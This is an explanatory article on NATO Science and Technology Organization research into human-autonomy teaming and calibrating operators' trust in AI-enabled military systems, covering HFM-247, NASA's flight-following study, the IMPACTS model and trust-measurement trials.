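# NATO Science and Technology Organization research on human-autonomy teaming and trust in AI-enabled systems

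## What is NATO's research on human-autonomy teaming, and who does it?

NATO's member nations pool defence research through the Science and Technology Organization (STO). Part of this research concerns human-autonomy teaming, in which people and autonomous systems share a task, communicate about it and adjust who does what. For example, a drone operator can team with software that plans the drone's route, or a staff officer with a program that sorts incoming reports. Researchers in this field study how to divide the work, how far people should rely on the machine's output, and what information people need from the machine to judge that output.

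Human-autonomy teaming is a small part of NATO STO's large research programme. STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) lists nearly 400 activities involving about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report*, an overview of its research on artificial intelligence between 2010 and 2021, includes "human-machine symbiosis" as one of seven areas, along with others such as unmanned vehicles and command systems. These areas overlap, since people have to operate the vehicles and read the output of the command systems.

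### How the organization works

The STO reports to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors. The Science and Technology Board, made up of senior defence research officials from member nations, governs the STO. NATO's Chief Scientist chairs the Board and advises the Council on science.

The scientific and technical committees, most of which are called panels, sit under the Board. The two most relevant to this subject are Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) and Information Systems Technology (IST). There were seven committees at the start of 2024, and during that year NATO STO created an eighth, for technology and science incubation, to begin work in 2025. The trade publisher Halldale reports in *NATO STO Bodies Hold landmark Business Meetings* that NATO set up the older committees in 1997 under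 a predecessor of STO, the Research and Technology Organisation. According to NATO's web page *Science and Technology Organization*, last updated in 2023, STO was formed by merging that organisation with the NATO Undersea Research Centre, after allied leaders decided in 2010 to reform NATO's agencies.

An idea for research can come from a nation, a scientist in the network, a committee member or a NATO body. At least four nations must support it. The panel must then unanimously endorse a written proposal, normally at one of its two business meetings a year. The work goes ahead unless the Board objects within two weeks. If an idea is not ready, the panel can first set up an exploratory team to run a pilot study, which does not usually need the full Board's approval.

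Most of the work on teaming has come from research task groups, which are temporary teams of national experts to whom a panel gives one problem for at most three years. The experts come from government laboratories, armed forces, universities and industry, and the nations pay for their research. A group may run a field trial or demonstrate technology, but what it can test depends heavily on what the participating laboratories bring. So its report is more likely to gather experiments that several nations ran on different systems, whose results are harder to compare, than to describe one large experiment that the whole group designed.

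The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), in La Spezia, Italy, is STO's own laboratory, with a permanent scientific and engineering staff. It operates NATO's two research vessels, and its engineers can build a prototype and test it at sea. Customers pay for its research directly. One of them is Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the alliance's future forces. The other two parts of STO are the Collaboration Support Office in Paris, which supports the panels' network of scientists, and the Office of the Chief Scientist in Brussels.

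### What it publishes

A research task group usually ends its work with a technical report of its members' joint findings and recommendations. The report's authority rests on the members' expertise and the evidence they had. The unanimous votes described above decide whether the work should start, but do not bind any government to the conclusions. A technical report is neither NATO policy nor military doctrine.

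Symposia, workshops and specialists' meetings produce proceedings, which are collections of papers. A symposium paper represents its authors' views and does not commit the panel or NATO to them. The papers in one volume can disagree with each other and can range from controlled experiments to untested proposals.

STO may also publish a technical evaluation report after a symposium, in which an evaluator who followed the meeting assesses the papers and discussion and suggests next steps. The report is a good guide to what specialists found convincing at the time, but it is weaker evidence for any particular result because the evaluator reviewed the experiments without repeating them.

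A document's catalogue number shows its type. In STO-MP-HFM-377, for example, "MP" stands for meeting proceedings, "HFM" for the panel and 377 for the activity; a technical report has "TR" instead of "MP". The open record is incomplete because NATO STO puts only its publicly releasable publications online, and its published list of activities for 2024 also covers only the releasable part of the programme.

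### From supervising machines to working with them

The idea of a machine as a crew member is older than STO. Between 1988 and 1997, researchers met in a series of workshops on the "human-electronic crew" to discuss how aircrew and increasingly capable cockpit software might work as a team. Later, the task group HFM-078 studied the human factors of unmanned vehicles, and HFM-170 studied how operators could supervise several uninhabited systems at once. HFM-247 then studied human-autonomy teaming itself, and STO held a symposium on it in 2018. The work continues in HFM-AVT-420, a group on human-swarm interaction that the HFM panel shares with the Applied Vehicle Technology panel. The group runs from 2025 to 2028, according to a list of activities from the Turkish Ministry of National Defence.

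Under supervisory control, the older model, a person sets a goal, the machine pursues it and reports back, and the person watches for problems and intervenes when needed. This works well enough while the machine's job is narrow and one person can monitor it. It works less well as the number of vehicles grows, because the operator has less attention for each, and when the software begins to plan, because a person who sees only a finished plan cannot easily tell whether it is good.

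Teaming adds two-way communication to supervision, along with a division of labour that can change during the task. When an uncrewed aircraft searches a valley for vehicles, a supervising operator draws the route, watches the video and intervenes if something looks wrong. In a team, the aircraft's software might also signal that haze has made its identifications unreliable, and offer to continue the search while the operator identifies the vehicles. The operator could accept, refuse or send the aircraft somewhere else.

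NASA contributed to HFM-247 and argued in its 2017 presentation to the group, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, that automation should communicate in a more human, goal-directed manner and explain its recommendations. Operators would then be able to trust it more when trust is appropriate and less when it is not. They would still supervise the machine, but concentrate on the moments when it is most likely to fail.

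Other researchers define the term without requiring the machine to resemble a colleague. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the HFM-377 proceedings, defines human-machine teaming as an approach in which designers allocate functions between people and AI agents with performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments in mind.

Whether "teammate" is the right word is open to dispute. At a London conference in November 2026, ten researchers argued that the choice between "tool" and "teammate" conflates three questions: what the system can do, how the people who work with it see it, and what responsibilities it should have. RC Trust, a research centre in Germany's Ruhr region and one of the institutions involved, summarised the paper in *Tool or Team-Mate?*. The point also applies to military systems. Software may take over part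 of a task halfway through, as a good teammate would, while its operators regard it as equipment, and neither fact determines who is responsible for a mistake.

Related research deals with meaningful human control, which means people understand an AI-enabled system well enough, and can intervene early enough, for its effects to follow from informed human decisions. STO studied this in a separate group, HFM-330, whose December 2025 report came out on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

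### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In ordinary speech, "trusting" a machine can mean believing in it, using it, or both, but research on teaming needs to keep these apart. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Researchers commonly measure this attitude with questionnaires. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs and behaves under given conditions. The definition includes conditions because the same software may deserve trust over open sand but very little over a rocky seabed.

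Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or ignores the output. An experimenter can record it from the operator's actions without asking about feelings. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. An operator with ten seconds to decide may accept a recommendation that she doubts. Another may have great confidence in a system and still check every output because the rules of the job require it. An experiment that measures only trust or only reliance therefore leaves the other uncertain.

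Calibrated trust is trust that matches how trustworthy a system is in a given situation. People who trust the system more than it deserves (over-trust) are inclined to accept wrong outputs, while people who trust it less than it deserves (under-trust) are inclined to discard correct outputs or redo work the system did well. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept automated output and overlook information that contradicts it. It concerns how people handle evidence, so it can occur even in people who don't think highly of the system. For example, a tired operator may accept the system's answer without looking at the image beside it, regardless of how much trust she would report on a questionnaire.

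An invented example shows why the situation matters. Suppose a mine detector labels each object in underwater images as a mine or as harmless. It is right 90% of the time in clear water and 60% in murky water. An operator working alone is right 75% of the time in both, and the two conditions are equally common. For each object, the operator either accepts the detector's label or ignores it and decides alone.

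| What the operator does | Right in clear water | Right in murky water | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the detector's label | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never accepts it | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accepts it only in clear water | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Accepts it only in murky water | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

Averaged over the two conditions, the detector and the operator are equally accurate, so the detector's average accuracy doesn't help the operator decide whether to use it. An operator who always accepts its labels over-trusts it in murky water and loses 15 percentage points there, while one who never accepts them under-trusts it in clear water and loses the same amount. Accepting a random half of the labels in each condition also leaves the operator right 75% of the time. The improvement to 82.5% comes entirely from accepting the labels in clear water but not in murky water.

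The advantage also depends on judging the water correctly. If the operator mistakes clear water for murky, or the reverse, in a share *e* of cases, each mistake lowers the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points. Overall accuracy is then (82.5 − 15*e*)%, provided that the mistakes are unrelated to how hard the object is to identify. With one misjudgement in five, accuracy falls to 79.5%. If the operator judges the water no better than chance, accuracy falls back to 75% and the advantage disappears.

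Real mine hunting is more complicated than this example. A missed mine can sink a ship, while a false alarm may require only a second look, but a single accuracy figure gives both errors equal weight. The example also gives the operator a visible cue, the clarity of the water, that exactly matches the detector's reliability. Many AI systems fail for reasons their operators cannot see, so those operators need some other way to know when to doubt the system.

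## What did NATO's study groups conclude about people and machines working as a team?

HFM-247, the task group on human-autonomy teaming, proposed that machines should show their reasoning, announce their planned actions and keep to agreements about who does what. The group tried to write such solutions down as "team design patterns", but judged that it had not yet established that these patterns were useful.

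Twenty scientists from seven nations took part in HFM-247. They reviewed research on human teams and drew on ten technical activities that the nations carried out. A later American review, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), also started from human teams, which can coordinate and fill roles beyond the skills of any one person. Human teammates manage much of this without special equipment because they share a language, can often guess what a colleague is about to do, and can ask when they are unsure. Designers have to build the equivalents into a machine, and HFM-247 made proposals for what to build.

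### The proposed solutions

One proposal was dialogue management, which means controlling when the person and the machine exchange messages and what those messages are about. Software that reports every event immediately will eventually interrupt an operator during a more urgent task.

The group also proposed working agreements, which are explicit rules about who does which task and when the machine may act without asking. For example, an uncrewed aircraft might be allowed to change altitude to avoid cloud but have to ask its operator before leaving its search area. If the operator becomes busy, she can loosen the rule for ten minutes.

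Transparency lets the operator see what the machine is doing and its level of confidence. HFM-247 paired it with explicit communication of intent, which lets the operator see what the machine will do next. An aircraft that displays a turn before starting it, rather than explaining it afterwards, gives the operator a chance to object.

A team design pattern combines such solutions in a reusable description of how people and machines divide and coordinate a recurring kind of task. The idea comes from architecture and, later, software engineering, where a pattern describes a recurring problem and a solution to it. If this worked for teams too, the designers of a mine-hunting system could borrow an arrangement from aviation instead of starting from scratch.

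### A medical emergency, step by step

NASA's work for the group shows how the proposals fit together in one mission. Its 2017 presentation to HFM-247, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reported progress on four goals: a conceptual model of teaming, simulations to test the model, patterns of teaming solutions, and a reusable software agent due that October.

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, reduces the model to three principles. The operator and the automation should communicate in both directions, the automation should give its reasons in terms the operator uses, and the operator should direct how they divide the work. The researchers built these principles into a simulated ground station, where one operator follows up to 30 airliners and helps their pilots when something goes wrong.

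The station includes the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a program that ranks the airports an aircraft could divert to. It scores each airport on factors such as fuel, weather, distance and approach risk, then combines these into a single score. An early version showed little about how it scored or weighted the factors.

Suppose a passenger falls critically ill. The pilot radios the ground station, or an alert moves the aircraft up the operator's list. If the flight has to divert, the operator selects the "medical emergency" play, one of 13 in the system. As in sport, a play is a plan that the team knows in advance and can start by calling its name. The planner begins its search with weights preset for medical emergencies. A checklist also appears and serves as a simple working agreement, with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue.

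The planner then displays a table of airports. In the researchers' example, it put Cheyenne first because a trauma centre is three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was further from the airport. The table gives these distances in nautical miles instead of abstract scores, and a map shows the recommended route in grey before anyone sends it to the aircraft.

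An operator who disagrees can move a slider to change the weight of any factor and run the search again. In an invented example, the planner scores each airport out of 10 for medical care and for speed of arrival, multiplies the first score by a weight *w* and the second by 1 − *w*, and adds the results. Cheyenne scores 9 for care and 5 for speed, while Denver scores 4 and 9. Cheyenne's total is 5 + 4*w* and Denver's is 9 − 5*w*, so Cheyenne ranks first whenever *w* is above 4/9, or about 0.44. An operator who fears that the patient will not survive the longer flight can lower *w* below that point, which moves Denver to the top without her having to plan the diversion by hand.

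Once the operator and the pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the route and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it. The operator then decides how closely to keep following the flight.

### What NASA measured

Four airline dispatchers and two pilots tried the station. The dispatchers had a median of 11 years' experience, and each pilot had flown more than 10,000 hours. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming features and one without. The order varied between participants, and each scenario called for about six diversions. The version without the teaming features still had plays and ranked airports, but it had a paper checklist and lacked the sliders and the table of factors.

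All six participants preferred the version with the teaming features. Their average ratings were 8.33 for reducing workload and 8.67 for keeping up with important events, on a scale where 9 meant a full preference for that version. They were also more confident that they had chosen appropriate diversions, rating their confidence 7.83 out of 9 with the features and 6.33 without. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 points. This gain in confidence was the only statistically significant difference among the five comparisons of the two versions that Brandt and colleagues reported.

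These ratings are weak evidence that the diversions improved, because the participants could see which version had the new features and people can feel confident about a poor choice. The participants were also reluctant to let the planner decide for them, and one said it still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues examined how the same six people behaved. The participants rated their workload at regular intervals during the scenarios, and their ratings were lower with the teaming features. However, they took longer over each flight plan change. Cameras on the displays recorded where they looked during that time.

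| Average per flight-plan change | With teaming features | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101.2 s | 63.7 s | +37.5 s |
| Looking at the planner | 53.6 s | 27.5 s | +26.1 s |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 s | 20.7 s | +17.3 s |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 s | 15.5 s | −5.9 s |

The differences in total time and in time on the planner were statistically significant, while the other two were not. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 68 seconds for the delay. An airliner cruising at 450 knots covers nearly five nautical miles in 37.5 seconds. That delay may not matter when the destination has bad weather, but it could matter in a fire.

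Workload can fall even when decisions take longer, because reading reasons from one table may take less effort than piecing them together from instruments and charts. The extra time may also have been useful, since an operator who examines the reasons has a chance to catch a bad recommendation. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the extra time led to better diversions, but could not tell from their measurements.

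When a fire broke out in an aircraft's lavatory, five of the six participants used the sliders to change the weight on distance. No more than two changed any weight in any other type of event. This was probably because the preset weights for a fire did not match the operators' priorities. The sliders let them correct this, but at a moment when they had little time to spare, and a better preset would have made the change unnecessary for most of them. Adjusting the weights accounts for only part of the extra time. When participants left the sliders alone, they still looked at the planner for an average of 41.9 seconds, compared with 27.5 in the plain version, although that difference was not statistically significant.

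The researchers switched on the table, sliders and electronic checklist together, so it is hard to say which feature caused any of these effects. The two accounts of the test also differ about the plain version. Brandt and colleagues write that a window on the map gave reasons for the recommended airport in both versions, whereas Strybel and colleagues show the reasons only in the version with teaming features. If both versions gave reasons, even the plain one was partly transparent, and the test compared two degrees of transparency.

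The station's voice functions showed why a team needs dialogue management. Participants generally found the spoken alerts useful, but the alerts played while the operator and the pilot were talking, which Brandt and colleagues described as a lack of etiquette. Speech recognition worked for only some participants, and on average participants did not prefer it to the mouse.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, a chapter for HFM-247's report, Shively (2017) concluded that the data suggested potential advantages and disadvantages of teaming. This is a fair conclusion from a demonstration with six people. The demonstration supports further development of the interface, but it does not show that teaming makes flights safer.

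### How to tell whether a team is effective

A team can improve by one measure while getting worse by another, as NASA's participants did when their workload fell but their decisions slowed. Strybel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether the whole system achieves its mission, how the operator and the automation each perform, and how well the two collaborate. They also recommend testing operators of varying skill in both routine and abnormal situations, over long-term use, and with enough participants to detect a difference. NASA's test, with experienced professionals and two short scenarios full of emergencies, met few of these conditions.

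Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, also contributed a paper on measuring the effectiveness of human-autonomy teams to HFM-300, STO's symposium on such teams. The symposium brought more than 160 participants to Southsea, England, in October 2018. Whether a military team is judged effective can depend on the measure chosen. For example, a reconnaissance crew that finds every vehicle but takes twice as long has done well if the commander wanted a complete picture, but badly if the column was about to move.

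### Who changes the division of labour

NASA left this decision to the operator, while Brand and Schulte (2021) gave more of it to the software. They designed an assistant for military helicopter crews who control several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit, and built it into a helicopter simulator. The assistant behaves like an additional crew member. It estimates the crew's current and upcoming workload and tasks, and varies how much it helps, which changes how the crew and the automation share the work.

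An overloaded pilot may have no attention left for handing out tasks, and that is when an adaptive assistant should help most. But the assistant can misjudge the workload and take over a task the pilot wanted to keep, and the crew then has to keep track of who is doing what. As a compromise, the crew could make a working agreement before take-off on which tasks the assistant may take over by itself and which it may only offer to take.

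A team design pattern should record choices like these, and researchers are still working out how to write one. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, propose combining patterns with levels of automation, an older way of describing how much of a task a machine performs. They argue that teams in volatile and uncertain settings, where failures have immediate and severe consequences, must be able to shift tasks and control as the situation changes.

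NASA's test shows that the level of automation alone doesn't fully describe how a person and a machine work together. In both versions of the ground station, the planner recommended an airport and a person decided, so the level was much the same. Yet the operators saw different information in each version, could influence the planner in different ways, and took different amounts of time. A pattern can describe those differences, and the level makes patterns easier to compare.

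van Tuijn and colleagues present levels of automation and team design patterns together as a shared language. A common vocabulary would not by itself resolve HFM-247's doubt about usefulness. Designers would also have to show that they build better systems with the patterns than without them.

### The dispute over the word "team"

Critics object that the word "team" misdescribes the relationship between people and machines and may lead people to expect behaviour that no one has built in. Soldiers in a team share a purpose and owe each other loyalty, so each can expect the others to take risks on their behalf and to notice when an order no longer makes sense. A machine has no shared purpose or loyalty of this kind. NASA's planner is a mild example. It ranks airports by its weights, and when the weights for a lavatory fire were unsuitable, the operators had to notice.

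The HFM-300 symposium's evaluator answered that people can work in a team with a machine as long as they keep authority over it and designers avoid presenting it as human-like. These conditions address the worst practical consequences of calling the arrangement a team. An operator who has the final decision can overrule a machine that is working toward the wrong goal, and she is less likely to expect loyalty from a machine that displays a table of airports than from one that has a name and speaks. This doesn't refute the objection, however, because a machine under human authority still has no stake in the mission.

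In the panel discussion *Navigating The Advent Of Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), the psychologist Peter Hancock questioned whether human-machine teaming was advisable at all, since it might dehumanise people or lead them to give up their dominant place on Earth voluntarily. Keeping authority in human hands directly addresses the loss of dominance but does less to prevent dehumanisation, because a person can be formally in charge and still spend the day working to a machine's schedule.

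Supporters of the term can point out that people's perceptions of a machine affect how they work with it, whatever the machine really is. In a 2021 review also titled *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues describe emerging theoretical reasons to think that people experience autonomous systems differently from ordinary automation, and that this could affect the results of working together. If so, researchers need a term for the difference, though not necessarily "team".

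The evaluator's advice also seems at odds with NASA's aim of making automation communicate in a "more human, goal-directed" manner. The two are easier to reconcile if "human" refers to the content of a message rather than the machine's appearance. NASA's table described a diversion in the terms a dispatcher would use, such as the distance to a trauma centre, without giving the automation a face or a personality.

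## How can an operator's trust be matched to what a system can do?

There are two ways to match an operator's trust to a system: give her better evidence about when it works, or change it so that it works when she expects it to. Researchers at STO's laboratory and in several NATO countries have proposed methods for both. Their trials have mostly recorded what people thought of a system, and few have checked whether trust rose where the system was reliable and fell where it was not.

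### How trust goes wrong

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shows how a good record can mislead. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for people who test American military systems, recounts that Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Both times the operators could have worked out that the tracks were not missiles and stopped the engagement, but they had been trained to trust the system rather than question unusual reports.

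Patriot's success against missiles was poor evidence that it could recognise an aircraft, and the Army's tests had left a gap in this area. The tests included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties over Iraq, many with features the tests had lacked.

Experience does not always bring an operator's trust into line with what a system can do. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a review of automation research for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, finds that people are usually wary of strangers but often expect a new machine to work perfectly. When it makes a mistake, they tend to overcorrect and trust it less than its performance justifies.

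Mayer also uses a model by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir that traces trust to a person's disposition, the situation and what the person has learned about the system. Disposition includes culture and personality, while the situation includes workload, risk and mood. Training mainly affects the learned part, so crews from two allied nations could take the same course on the same system and still trust it to different degrees.

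### Three military uses of AI

Mayer divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support. He argues that misplaced trust is least dangerous in data analysis and most dangerous in decision support.

Data analysis software may merge sensor feeds, translate messages or monitor a network for intruders. Operators are likely to trust it highly from the start and may not notice how much it has shaped what they see. Mayer suggests interfaces that show how sound the underlying data are, and software that estimates confidence in its own conclusions. But such an estimate can have the same flaws as the conclusion it accompanies, and an operator in a hurry may not look at it. A second sensor, where there is one, offers a better check.

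Operators may initially trust autonomous vehicles and weapons too little. Mayer cites an Australian study that found deep scepticism of autonomous weapons among service members. Human-like speech can lead people to trust a system too much, so he puts more weight on training with the machines, although trust that soldiers learn in a safe setting may not suit a battlefield. Heather Roff and David Danks, whose work he discusses, propose that one member of each unit get to know the system closely and act as its "liaison officer", so that the others can rely on that person's judgement. This saves training time, but any mistake the liaison officer makes then affects the whole unit.

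A commander who chooses among courses of action generated by AI decision support is also trusting the software that processed the sensor data and the autonomous units that will carry out the plan. Time pressure makes checking harder. In virtual experiments by the US Army, people tended to micromanage their drone swarms and consistently lost to units under AI control. Mayer expects results like this to tempt commanders to stop asking whether the system deserves their trust.

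He also points out that people trust machines that behave predictably, but an enemy can learn to anticipate a predictable machine. Designers might ease this conflict by varying a drone's manoeuvres while keeping its limits fixed, so that its own side always knows what it will not do. Mayer's account is a review, and he did not test the remedies. Its main value is in showing that one remedy will not suit every use. A campaign to increase trust might help a unit that refuses to use its robots, but would make matters worse for analysts who already accept whatever appears on their screens.

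### Practising in a simulation

Operators can make some of their mistakes before a system enters service. Mansfield, Caamaño and colleagues at CMRE, STO's maritime laboratory, designed an online wargame to find out which new technologies bring trust to the right level (*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems*, 2022).

The players have to decide whether to reopen a harbour after reports of suspicious behaviour by a terrorist organisation. Autonomous underwater vehicles survey the harbour. While closed, it loses money, and the closure may also disrupt a peacekeeping operation. The researchers included these stakes because, they write, without a possible loss players "will just play with interesting things".

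Each player first answers a questionnaire about autonomous systems. A simulation then runs the harbour survey with current technology, and the team decides whether it trusts the results enough to reopen. Next, the team picks three technologies from more than 60 proposals, and the simulation runs again with results that reflect those choices. The team decides again whether to reopen, and in a final round it can pick different technologies. By comparing the answers, the researchers hope to see how each technology changes trust.

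Mansfield and colleagues also suggest using the first round to even out the teams' initial trust. A team with above-average trust could see the vehicles perform poorly, and a sceptical team could see them do very well. This would make the teams easier to compare, but it would not calibrate their trust. If the real vehicles are reliable, staged failures would mislead the players, because a simulator can calibrate trust in a real system only to the extent that it fails where the real system fails.

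The first trial, in June 2021, had one team of two players, an expert on autonomous systems and a relative newcomer. It used a simplified simulation and fewer technologies than planned. Players and observers found the structure clear, but the team had to express its trust as a single whole number, and the two players could not always agree on one. The trial showed that the game was playable and that a team score can hide a real difference between teammates. It was too small to show whether any technology improved trust. The researchers plan to rely less on surveys and more on how players use the software.

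### The IMPACTS model

In *IMPACTS*, the Canadian researchers Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) reviewed earlier models of trust and judged that few were practical for designers. They started with the machine rather than the operator, and proposed seven characteristics that a system must have to gain and keep its human partner's trust. The initials of these characteristics spell the model's name.

They used the model to design the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, a decision aid for crews of armed drones. In earlier Canadian trials, crews had lost track of the situation while engaging a target, and their missions had failed. The aid leads the crew through ten steps towards releasing a weapon. The crew must ask a higher authority for permission twice, first after identifying the target and again after planning the strike and estimating the harm to civilians.

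| Characteristic | What the model requires | How the decision aid provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The system supports the operator's goal and makes its own aim clear | A status board shows the next step |
| Measurability | People can observe the system's actions and look for patterns | Users can compare information across several displays |
| Performance | The system is reliable and predictable | It consistently prevents the crew from firing before they have permission |
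| Adaptivity | The system adjusts to changes in the person, the machine or the surroundings | It produces a different checklist when the mission changes |
| Communication | Information flows both ways, at the right time and in a useful form | The higher authority can return a request with the inadequate items marked |
| Transparency | The operator can see what the system is doing and why | The board shows why a step has stalled |
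| Security | The system withstands accidents and attacks | It refuses a strike that breaks its stored rules and suggests an alternative |

The security feature is closer to a safety check than to a defence against attack, since an intruder who altered the stored rules might get past it. The list also mixes characteristics that make a system more trustworthy, such as better performance, with others that mainly lead people to trust it, such as better communication, which can make an unreliable system more persuasive.

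The documented link between STO and the decision aid is the aid's requirement for agility, the ability to cope with changing circumstances, which Hou and colleagues based on a 2013 report by the STO task group SAS-085.

### What the exercise measured

The researchers tried out the aid at Autonomous Warrior, an exercise in Australia in November 2018. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries that is separate from NATO, ran the exercise. The aid was one part of a larger system for controlling many uncrewed vehicles. Part of that system was also called IMPACT, but it is unrelated to the trust model.

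In the live trials, seven military experts watched an experienced operator direct real and simulated vehicles through three scenarios. In the simulated trials, they took turns as the operator and protected a site against hostile intruders. Each expert rated the control system twice, on a scale from 1 to 7, for reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security.

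Four of the seven named the decision aid among the control system's three greatest strengths. One called it "the most trustworthy of the whole thing", and another said it took a lot of stress away from the operator. However, the ratings covered the whole control system, because the exercise combined too many prototypes to assess each separately. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise "only indirectly assessed" their model and call for direct tests.

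These results are good evidence that the experts liked the aid and found it useful, but the sample is small. Even if the seven had been chosen at random, four out of seven agreeing would be consistent with anything from about 18% to 90% of such experts agreeing. More importantly, the results do not show whether the experts' trust matched what the system could do, because experts who trusted it too much could have given the same answers. The researchers do not report a comparison with crews who lacked the aid, or whether the experts trusted the system less when it was less reliable.

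Hou and colleagues nevertheless describe the aid as contributing to calibrated trust, because it showed the status of an engagement and stopped the engagement whenever the check on civilian harm failed. Showing the status could help an operator judge when to rely on the system. Stopping the engagement limits the damage from over-trust without changing what the operator believes, which may be the more valuable protection in a weapon system.

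In *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, Hou (2024) extends the model to a system that would continuously evaluate and calibrate trust, which HFM-247 had also called for. Hou compares this to homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Such a system would need running estimates of the operator's trust and of its own trustworthiness, and it would need to respond to them appropriately. The 2021 paper suggests that a machine that has lost its partner's trust could give more detailed feedback or switch to more accurate algorithms. More accurate algorithms would make the machine more trustworthy, but more detailed feedback might restore trust without fixing the fault.

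### Why trust is hard to measure

Questionnaires are cheap and easy to use in an exercise. But as Mansfield and colleagues point out, some people cannot describe their own trust accurately and others may not want to. Physiological signals, such as brain activity or the skin's electrical response, avoid this problem, but researchers still have to compare them with people's own reports to interpret them. Many questionnaires also come from research on human teams or ordinary automation, and *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that they may miss what is specific to teams that include autonomous systems.

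The alternative is to infer trust from reliance, but reliance also depends on how risky the task seems and how confident people are in their own ability. An operator who doubts the machine may still use it because she doubts herself more. And if the machine acts unless someone stops it, an operator who trusts it looks the same as one who is distracted, because both do nothing.

Whichever measure researchers choose, a test of calibration has to vary how reliable the system really is. The invented mine detector is right 90% of the time in clear water and 60% in murky water, and the operator alone is right 75% of the time. Suppose she accepts a share *c* of its labels in clear water and *m* in murky water, but can't tell which individual labels are wrong. If the two conditions are equally common, her overall accuracy is 75 + 7.5(*c* − *m*) per cent, so a display that raises *c* and *m* equally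 has no effect on it.

| Display | Labels accepted in clear water | Labels accepted in murky water | Right in clear water | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| Raises trust everywhere | 90% | 90% | 88.5% | 75% |
| Helps her see when to doubt the detector | 80% | 30% | 87% | 78.75% |

If the displays were tested only in clear water, the one that raises the operator's trust in all conditions would look better. The display that helps her see when to doubt the detector is better overall, even though she accepts fewer labels with it than with the original display.

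Real experiments have found the same kind of difference. Mayer describes a study in which pilots who received computer advice on de-icing did better than pilots without it when the advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong. If the advice had always been correct, the study would have shown only the benefit.

Many studies of transparency do not answer this question. Hou and colleagues cite two in which people trusted a system more after it showed them its uncertainty or its reasoning, but in one of them workload also rose and decisions took longer. More trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the system too little. *Developing AI Trust* cites research in which transparency lowered trust in trustworthy systems, and other work suggesting that the mere appearance of transparency can reassure people.

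### Current practice in the United States

In 2023 the US defence department set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust. As part of this effort, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live firing (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). The systems included armed drones and four-legged robots. The researchers gave out questionnaires and spent a month with soldiers before, during and after force-on-force exercises, recording them with body cameras and microphones. They then used the terrain and the errors from earlier events to build a virtual environment, where they measured soldiers' reliance on the weapons as well as their reported trust.

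The team wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones did not cover trust in weapons during battle. It asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The researchers then applied factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer in related ways, to the responses from three events. They found four groups. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another its danger or negligence, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth was hard to interpret because its questions were favourable to trust but counted against it in the statistics. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

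One live-fire event came close to a proper test of whether soldiers' trust matched their drones' performance. Eighteen soldiers in three groups used drones to drop training rounds on targets, and the drones' degree of success differed between groups by design. Well-calibrated trust should have differed in the same way. The event ended when all three drones had broken, and the researchers had not finished analysing their data when the paper appeared. The breakdowns gave the soldiers good reason to trust the drones less, but they also make it harder to separate the effect of the planned differences from that of watching the drones fail.

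### Whether trust is one thing

The American questionnaire might have produced four groups because its questions were poor, or because trust in a weapon consists of several attitudes. *Developing AI Trust* gives reasons to take the second explanation seriously. It counts more than 100 definitions of trust in technology and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, and argues that trust depends on who is trusting the system and for what purpose. An operator needs to know what the system can do and when, while a regulator needs evidence that it is fit for approval. Testers therefore need to take account of the people involved when they assess trust, and to repeat the assessment because an AI system may change as it learns.

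If this is right, designers can at most make a machine trustworthy for certain uses and give people honest evidence of that. They cannot build trust into it. The objection applies most strongly to IMPACTS, because its seven characteristics all belong to the machine, although they are still a useful checklist for designers. It also applies to collecting one trust score from a whole team, as in the CMRE game. It applies less to Mayer's account, which allows the same person to trust different systems, or the same system in different situations, for different reasons.

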